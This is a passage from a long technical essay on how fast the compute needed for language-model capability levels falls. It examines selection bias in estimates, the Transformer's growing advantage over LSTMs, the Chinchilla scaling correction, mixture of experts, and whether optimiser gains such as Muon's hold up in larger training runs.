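All these estimates come from models that companies chose to train, and they don't choose the size of a training run at random. They typically test their methods in small experiments first. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the results, because Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve over time and that all developers are equally good in any given year.

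The bias can be in either direction. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the benefit of those methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. But a developer with better methods may be able to stay ahead with a smaller training run, and if this is common, the estimate will be too high. In a simulation based on the dataset sizes from the 2024 study, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

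Controlled experiments give some evidence about which bias is present. They put the exponent for training data at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated about 0.04 from published models. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. This applies to the exponential growth rate, so a 3x annual fall in the compute needed would shrink to around 1.13x. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless told Epoch AI's readers that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

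The same problem affects forecasts of the next capability level. If the biggest developers also have the best methods, comparing models across companies exaggerates the effect of compute, and a forecast based on that comparison will underestimate how much compute the next level needs. Fitting a separate line at each score avoids estimating an exponent, but it still mixes progress over time with differences between companies, as the releases of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week apart show.

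### Training for the benchmarks

A newer model can also match an older one on a benchmark because its developer trained it for that kind of test. If its other abilities lag behind the older model's, the benchmark result overstates how far the compute needed for the older model's general capability has fallen. Scher accepts that later models are more likely to have been trained for the kinds of tests used. His index also gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model uses tools and takes several steps, and hardly any developers trained models for such tasks in 2023.

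*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this effect by comparing models' estimated capability on benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with their estimated capability on benchmarks that none of those developers had reported. The estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

That is equivalent to a couple of months of frontier progress, but it looks larger in terms of compute. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in training compute. If it built up over a single year, it would account for a noticeable part of a 6x fall. The test may also miss some of the effect, since training for a reported mathematics benchmark will probably help with an unreported one. Ho thinks benchmark-directed training should make people only slightly more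 sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

Once a test exists and developers know what a good answer looks like, they can train towards it, which reduces the compute needed to reach an established level. Developers training the first model to do a new kind of task have less to aim at, so this saving may not carry over to higher levels.

### Would catch-up progress alone look the same?

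If reducing the compute needed at lower capability levels also reduces it at higher ones, it should fall at many levels, and it does. But the data include each level only once some model has reached it, so the same pattern could arise if the compute needed for each level fell only after that point.

OpenAI described a similar pattern in its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, in which a new capability first takes a large amount of compute and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. Once one developer has succeeded, others know the goal is achievable. They may also learn how it was done, or train on the first model's outputs.

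Suppose that in 2024 three capability levels would take 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and that developers have reached only the first.

| | 2024 | 2025, if savings reach all levels | 2025, if savings reach only the first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Second level | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Third level | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

Someone tracking the first level would see the compute needed fall tenfold in either case. In the last column, a developer could still reach the second level in 2025 by using the full 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed for that level might then fall tenfold by 2026. After a few years, the recorded rate of decline would be the same at every level, even though no saving had ever reduced the compute needed to reach a new level.

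In 2025, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would reach the third level in one of the two cases and only the second in the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a measure that is more useful for telling these cases apart, the yearly rise in capability among models trained with about the same compute. Capability rose in all 19 compute ranges examined, from about 10^23 to 10^26.6 FLOP, with a median rise of 0.4 units a year. But in most of these ranges, larger runs had already reached the higher capability levels, so catch-up progress could explain the rise. The two highest ranges contain only three models each.

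There is other evidence against catch-up progress as the whole explanation. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the combined scale, slightly above Grok 4's 2.51, despite its smaller training run. Better methods can evidently raise the frontier, but they needn't be the same methods that reduced the compute needed to reach older capability levels. Reasoning training may have added abilities that a larger run of the old kind would not have produced.

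Scher's data also give a lower bound on how far compute fell at one higher level. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 21.5 on his index. Two and a half years later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with less than a fifth of that compute. If GPT-4's methods would have needed a larger training run to reach 65, the compute needed for that level fell at least fivefold, and possibly by far more. Since 65 was well beyond what GPT-4 could do, progress after early 2023 clearly wasn't limited to levels that models had already reached. But proprietary models with no compute estimates may have reached 65 before DeepSeek did, and the comparison leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to produce their answers.

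A direct test would be to use the fall in compute at a lower capability level to predict how much the first model at the next level will need, and to record the prediction before anyone trains that model. The forecasts by Scher and Shah don't provide this test, because DeepSeek had already reached the level they chose.

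## Which design changes save more as training runs grow?

Published models differ in size, training data, developer and date at once, so comparing them rarely shows whether a saving at one capability level also exists at a higher one. Controlled experiments suit this question better. Gundlach and colleagues used them to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They traced most of what they could explain to two changes that save more compute in larger runs.

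### The LSTM, the Transformer and later refinements

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory that it uses to predict the next token. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to connect each token directly to all the earlier ones. During training it can process every token in a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next. But the amount of calculation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length.

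Developers have replaced many parts of the Transformer since 2017. To measure how much compute each replacement saves, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one component of a model or swap it for an older one. They made one change at a time to a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
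|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-RMSNorm | Post-RMSNorm | Rescales signals before attention rather than after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD | Sets how training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms signals within each layer | 1.17x |
| Pre-RMSNorm | Pre-layernorm | Simplifies the rescaling formula | 1.09x |
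| Cosine schedule | Older schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | under 1.05x |

None of these gains reaches 2x, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When the researchers put four older components back at once, to make what they call a Retro Transformer, the individual gains multiplied to 3.55x, but the modern version was measured to be 1.33 times as efficient. With the switch from the LSTM included, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

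Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the comparison would overstate the modern engine's benefit. The measured totals are also uncertain, since using individual training runs instead of fitted lines changes the 1.33x to 2.7x and the 7.9x to 5.9x. But for the full change from the LSTM, both methods give much less than the product of the individual gains, so a forecaster who multiplies published gains is likely to overestimate the combined saving.

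### A gap that widens with scale

The next experiments varied model size, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All the models were trained on the same web text dataset, with 40 tokens per parameter, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, a higher capability level. The 29-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, because an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach 2.5 according to the rounded fits, while training one with 20.5 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes only about 10^17.

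The Retro and modern Transformers improved at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the refinements since 2017 as scale-independent. That is reasonable within the range they tested, but a small difference in exponents can matter at larger scales. With these fits, the gain formula implies that the modern version's advantage would double from about 1.1x at 10^16 FLOP to 2.2x at 10^23.

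Extending the lines to 2017 levels of compute gives the Transformer an advantage of about 77x over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues had put it at 60x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20x to 50x from translation results published by the Transformer's inventors. In those results, a small Transformer matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system with 23 times less compute, and a larger one performed about as well as a group of combined models that took 52 times as much compute as it did. The two older systems had different designs, so the rise from 23x to 52x can't be attributed to scale alone. Still, all of these estimates are well above the 7.9x from the small runs. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

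### An error that cost little in small runs

Developers also have to decide how to split their compute between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

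Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's test models, an incomplete count of their parameters and a warm-up phase that stayed the same length in every run. Gundlach and colleagues assume Hoffmann's loss formula is correct and calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. Their equations give the following results for four budgets.

| Compute under the older rule (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla: parameters, tokens | Gain from switching |
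|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million, 1.8 billion | 28 million, 0.6 billion | 1.5x |
| 10^19 | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0x |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8x |
| 10^23 | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3x |

At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give nearly the same model. At 10^23, the older rule gives a model that is about 15 times too large and trained on too little text. The gain therefore shrinks at first and then grows.

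Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this explains why the correction took until 2022. He argues that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. A test at 10^19 FLOP would have shown no benefit from a change that saved about 7x at 10^23 FLOP. But the table's figures are calculated, and the historical saving may have been smaller, because it is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

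### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress by extending their results to the compute that notable models used in 2023. They get a 3,360x gain over the LSTM. Switching to a Transformer with Kaplan's division of compute accounts for a factor of 352, and correcting that division accounts for another factor of 3.7.

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On this scale, the two changes make up 88% of the total. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts models, for which the researchers assume a constant 2x taken from other studies.

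An earlier version of their paper gave different totals for the gain, 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025. The Transformer contributed 846x of the 2025 figure and the correction nearly 10x. Forethought discusses these older figures, as does Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter.

The current total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better training data or many minor improvements might explain the difference. But if Whitfill is right that the 22,000x estimate is badly biased, there may be no difference to explain, and coming close to that estimate does little to confirm the extrapolation.

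Forethought uses the older figures to show how much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x, and the compute needed for a fixed loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress at that scale would have been far slower still for a developer already using one.

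### How the reference method changes the rate of progress

The compute used to train notable models grew by about 4.1x a year. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, this growth will produce measured progress every year even without new inventions.

This explains why the gain of the mixture-of-experts series grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers. The models in the series all have the same design and differ only in the size of the training run. The rate of progress varies with the size of the run when measured against Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule.

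The 63% rate helps estimate how expensive today's models would have been with the methods of 2016. Forecasting the next capability level requires knowing how much cheaper it will be than with the methods developers already use, and for this series it won't be any cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues point out that one could keep measuring rapid progress against an old method indefinitely without gaining anything in practice.

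Byrnes thinks this explains most of the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found. He imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger. If its advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, he argues, Ho's method would show algorithms improving by about 50% a year, even though they hadn't changed since 2018.

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the method would make this mistake. The commenter argued that the data after 2018 include many models of different sizes from different years, so a statistical model should be able to detect if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But the commenter also conceded that release date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. The objection seems right in principle, so Byrnes's example shows how the halving time could be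 misleading but doesn't prove that it is.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He tests this against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy trained to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the drop could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning algorithms, 2.5x fuller use of the hardware and 8x better data. He chose these factors to see whether his account was plausible, so they aren't independent evidence for it. But they show that a very large fall in the cost of a low capability level is compatible with modest progress in design.

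### Advances that work only at scale

Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if it does little or even causes harm in small runs but helps considerably in large ones.

They used published results to classify the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention, which connects each token to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the calculation, had no effect on training compute. The compute-independent improvements were smaller, at about 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025),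 a summary by one of the study's co-authors, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. The same estimates would give a share of 86% to 89% on the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use.

The team then tested five of the changes in small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly it reached the unmodified model's loss.

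| Change | Group | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, but the support is weak. Neither of the compute-dependent changes saved compute, even in the larger model, where they were only less harmful. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half, although the model had only about doubled in size. If that decline continued, those changes would soon be worthless.

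The pattern may not continue, since two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also short, as a full-size model of this kind normally takes about 600,000 steps to finish training. Some of the figures also conflict. In the larger model, both multi-query and sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the researchers' definition should mean a gain of at least 1x.

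FlashAttention saved more in the larger training run when cost is measured in time, but not when it is measured in FLOP. It rearranges the attention calculation to suit the memory of modern chips, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. It cut training time by 22% for the smaller model (from 106 to 83 minutes) and by 34% for the larger one (from 484 to 320 minutes), but saved almost no FLOP at either size.

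### Mixture of experts

Researchers disagree most about mixture of experts. In mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without doing more calculation for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2x because several earlier comparisons found about that much or less. Sanderson and colleagues expect the design to help most in very large runs, partly because routing adds overhead and small experts have less room to specialise. Neither group tested this itself.

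The first detailed study, by Clark and colleagues in 2022, pointed the other way. As Krajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, restate it, their formula for the loss includes the factor

(1/E)^(b + c · log N)

where N is the size of the model and E, the expansion rate, grows with the number of experts. The exponent determines how much the extra experts reduce the loss. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) summarises the result as diminishing returns from routing as models grow. If the exponent kept shrinking, adding experts would eventually stop helping.

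But Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues object that this is too little text for larger models to reach their full potential. The problem is similar to the one with Kaplan's rule, and it means the benefit may have faded because of a shortage of data rather than a limit of the design.

More recent estimates are higher, but they vary widely. Forethought reports that Krajewski and colleagues found a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP and that a later study found 7x at 10^22, with the advantage over ordinary Transformers rising with compute in both studies. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, which is a 1.7x gain. Estimates for the same amount of compute thus differ about twelvefold. Because the studies use different kinds of experts and different reference models, comparing one study's figure at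 10^20 with another's at 10^22 doesn't show whether the gain grows with compute.

Theoretical work hasn't settled whether adding experts saves more as training runs grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out the conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would stay about the same at every scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws* adds that most studies vary the experts but keep attention and the other layers fixed, so they may not have compared the best versions of either design.

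The argument that the gain shrinks as training runs grow now looks weak, because it relied on a fixed amount of training data. The gain is more likely to grow, though its size is very uncertain. Forethought points out that if it grows, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the progress to 2023 than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from runs of roughly 10^17 FLOP to the scale of 2023 runs. Ho accepts that scale dependence is probably important, but calls extrapolating this far heroic. He notes that the strength of the effect could itself depend on scale, so a line that is straight for small runs might bend for larger ones.

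Even if both lines are straight, the total gain depends heavily on their slopes. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, a factor of 74. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because changing the exponents this way also changes the losses in the region where they have measurements. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case.

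The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, for both designs, and checked that one layer worked better than two. But they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets, and changing such settings can make a large difference. For example, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also trained the LSTM on 32-token stretches of text, compared with 128 for the Transformer, which may have made longer patterns harder for it to learn. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

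The study also excludes gains from better data and tokenizers, because the available estimates are too uncertain, and it doesn't cover post-training. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments hadn't included. One of the study's authors replied that they knew of many of these, but the study covered only 2012 to mid-2023. The omissions probably matter, because Ho observed recent progress without much growth in training compute, and a fixed design whose advantage depends on scale can't explain that. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

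These objections weaken the 3,360x estimate much more than the claim that the Transformer's advantage grew. The Transformer's saving was 7.9x at about 10^16 FLOP, while the other estimates for the large runs of 2017 range from 20x to 77x. A saving at a lower capability level can therefore understate the saving at a higher one, in this case by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

That underestimate arose when developers adopted a new design. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM does not make the next capability level cheaper for developers who already use Transformers. They would need another design that improves faster with scale than the Transformer, and it might look no better than the Transformer in small runs.

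## Do improvements found in small training runs hold up in large ones?

Developers rarely have enough compute to test an idea at the size they finally want to train. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, takes a hundredth of the compute, so a team can test about a hundred ideas at that size with the compute for one large run. Some teams test every option at a single small size and pick the best, while others train each option at several sizes and extrapolate its scaling law.

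Choosing the best option at one small size works only if the options rank the same way in larger models. Extrapolation allows the ranking to change, but it works only if the fitted trends continue at larger sizes. Both methods also require suitable settings at every size, because a better option can lose to a worse one that is better tuned. Developers seldom learn whether these assumptions held, because they train one large model with the option they chose. Even if it does well, they don't know how the rejected options would have performed.

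Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite also happens. In the same newsletter, Anson Ho suggests that training on human feedback would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4. Paino gives no failure rate, so the best evidence on how often small tests mislead comes from experiments that researchers have published in full.

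### Choosing training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, prepared 25 collections of text that differed in their sources and in how strictly filters had removed poor or duplicate pages. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every collection, including those the small runs would have ruled out, with three runs per size. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests.

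Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of these pairs were probably near-ties. For some collections, scores on most tests varied between repeated runs of the largest model, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

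The researchers tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none predicted better than ranking the options at a single size with the same compute. Such a ranking gets a pair wrong whenever the two options swap places at a larger size, so its success suggests that few swaps occurred in this range. But the measured trends often crossed, and the researchers found it difficult to tell real crossings from noise.

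Some abilities were much easier to predict than others. For ARC Easy, which consists of school science questions, runs with 100,000 times less compute gave consistently useful predictions. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the largest models gave predictions better than guessing. Small models also solved too few programming problems for their scores to be useful for ranking. Measuring the probability they gave to the correct answer instead raised the accuracy of the predictions to about 80%, but this didn't work for mathematics. This is a serious limitation for anyone pursuing a new capability, because small models may not have enough of it to measure.

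The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-4 used nearly 30,000 times as much. A correct ranking also doesn't show how much compute the better option saves, because an improvement can still rank first even if its gain shrinks from 1.4x to 1.1x in larger runs.

### An optimiser whose advantage shrank

Research on optimisers shows more clearly how the size of a gain changes between small and large training runs. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP work on whole grids of parameters, called matrices, and take account of how the parameters in each grid are related. Many papers have claimed that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

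In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these rival optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla scaling recommends. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change lowered it by that much. A full search would have taken too much compute for most of the larger models, so they fitted formulas to the best settings for smaller ones and extrapolated.

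"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned because several earlier papers had copied its settings from GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Another optimizer that was no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to save half the compute.

No other optimizer tested gained more than about 1.4x in token efficiency over a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the gains of Muon and SOAP had fallen to about 1.1x. A scaling law fitted to the results predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Muon would end up slightly worse than one trained with AdamW. Muon and SOAP also need more calculation for each step, up to about 10% more in a good implementation, so a 1.1x gain in tokens might save almost no compute. Muon didn't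 improve benchmark results either, as the 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the most text averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were also no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. A developer already using NAdamW would have gained little by switching to either. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among several refinements of the Transformer, which together saved much less than their individual gains implied.

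But more compute doesn't always reduce the gain. For a model of a given size, the advantage of Muon and SOAP grew as the researchers added training text. Whether the gain rises or falls in a larger run therefore depends partly on how developers divide the extra compute between model size and training text. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticises formulas based on total compute alone for hiding this difference. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), Muon kept a gain of 1.4x to 1.7x over AdamW across most ratios of text to parameters, though this wasn't a test of larger models. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text than under Chinchilla scaling, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured may overstate how much of the gain these developers would lose in larger runs.

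### Settings that have to change with size

The developers of the Kimi models, by contrast, had reported that Muon's gain held steady at 2x between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the studies disagreed because the research teams had chosen settings for their larger models in different ways.

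Searching for the best values of these settings, called hyperparameters, costs too much on a very large model, so developers need a rule for carrying them over from a small one. One widely used rule, the maximal update parameterisation (µP), is designed to keep the effect of each training step the same however wide the model's layers are.

For AdamW, the reasoning takes only a few steps. A layer turns its inputs x into outputs Wx, where W is a matrix of parameters, and each output is a sum over all d inputs. One training step changes W by ΔW, and AdamW makes each entry of ΔW roughly as large as the learning rate η. Because a layer's inputs for different texts resemble each other, the effects of these changes mostly add up instead of cancelling, so each output changes by about

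η · d

To keep this change constant, the learning rate η has to shrink in proportion to 1/d, so a layer 32 times as wide needs 1/32 the learning rate. Muon already controls the overall effect of each update, so its learning rate can stay the same at every width for layers with as many inputs as outputs.

This difference matters for weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In the usual implementation, the strength of the pull is the weight decay setting multiplied by the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that the pull should weaken roughly in proportion to 1/width. This happens automatically with AdamW, because µP lowers the learning rate, but not with Muon. A developer who uses Muon and leaves the weight decay setting unchanged therefore pulls too hard on the parameters of a larger model.

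The researchers tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used these rules to set up models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, an older relative of both, kept a gain of about 1.4x at every size. Without the rules, the gain shrank quickly. When the team reduced the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1x.

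A similar problem may have affected the earlier study. Wen and colleagues retuned only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because no other setting seemed to need retuning. They ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their extrapolated settings, but only for AdamW. If Muon's weight decay was wrong at that size, at least part of the decline came from the settings.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each matrix and of every update to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster. At 8 billion parameters, it also reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers picked the settings for both by hand.

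Small mistakes in the settings matter because loss changes slowly with compute. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, as some estimates suggest, a 1.1x gain in compute efficiency changes loss by only about 0.5%. A slightly wrong learning rate could easily hide a gain that small or make one appear where there is none.

µP doesn't solve the problem completely. Its mathematics describes layers of infinite width, and the best learning rate can still drift in real models. For SOAP, the rule failed until the researchers made the optimiser work on blocks of fixed size. A larger study of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, found that µP could set the learning rate much too high, and Qiu and colleagues recommend further checks if the width changes by more than a factor of ten. Their experiments make it likely that Muon's gain persists up to about a billion parameters, but they don't establish a 1.4x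 saving at the frontier.

### Problems that appear only in large runs

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested the optimisers on much larger models at NVIDIA. One mixture-of-experts model had 30 billion parameters, used 3 billion per token and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another had 72 billion, used 8 billion per token and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of GPT-4's training compute.

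| Test | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon did at least as well as AdamW on everything except mathematics in the larger model. The 72-billion-parameter comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect, because Muon also used batches twice as large. The researchers matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's instead of tuning each optimiser separately, and Qiu and colleagues consider that matching rule incorrect for Muon. So Muon remained useful well beyond a billion parameters, but these scores can't show whether its gain was nearer 1.1x or 1.4x.

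The NVIDIA results don't refute the forecast that Muon would lose its advantage at 7 billion parameters. That forecast was for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The NVIDIA models were trained on 125 and 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and Muon's gain tends to be larger with more training text.

A small test could easily have missed a problem with SOAP. To save time, its standard version updates some of its statistics only about every ten steps, and each update leaves out the newest batch. In a 621-million-parameter model trained with very large batches, this caused spikes in the loss that eventually died down. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same instability left the model much worse than one trained with AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed it by updating the statistics at every step and including the newest batch, after which SOAP matched Muon.

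SOAP failed in the larger run because of a shortcut in its implementation, and removing the shortcut required extra calculation at each step. Someone who had seen only the smaller run would have wrongly expected the saving to carry over, and the larger run alone might have led them to give up on SOAP by mistake.

Batch size can also become a limit in larger runs. Developers who spread a run across many chips want large batches to keep the chips busy, but AdamW makes less progress per token once batches get too large. Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of 100 million tokens. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only about 0.12 million tokens, so they consider their 1.4x figure a lower bound. If Muon lets a developer use more chips at once, it can shorten training even when it saves few FLOP.

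*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original Transformer needs so much memory for long texts that chips would sit idle most of the time. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduced the memory needed but made performance somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of that loss. This may help explain why Sanderson and colleagues found that multi-query attention made their small models less efficient, because the technique lowers performance without an offsetting benefit when memory isn't scarce.

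### The 600-fold fall behind nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the cost by combining many different savings. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy used eight newer chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours, at about $3 per chip-hour. The cost of this capability level therefore halved about every nine months for seven years.

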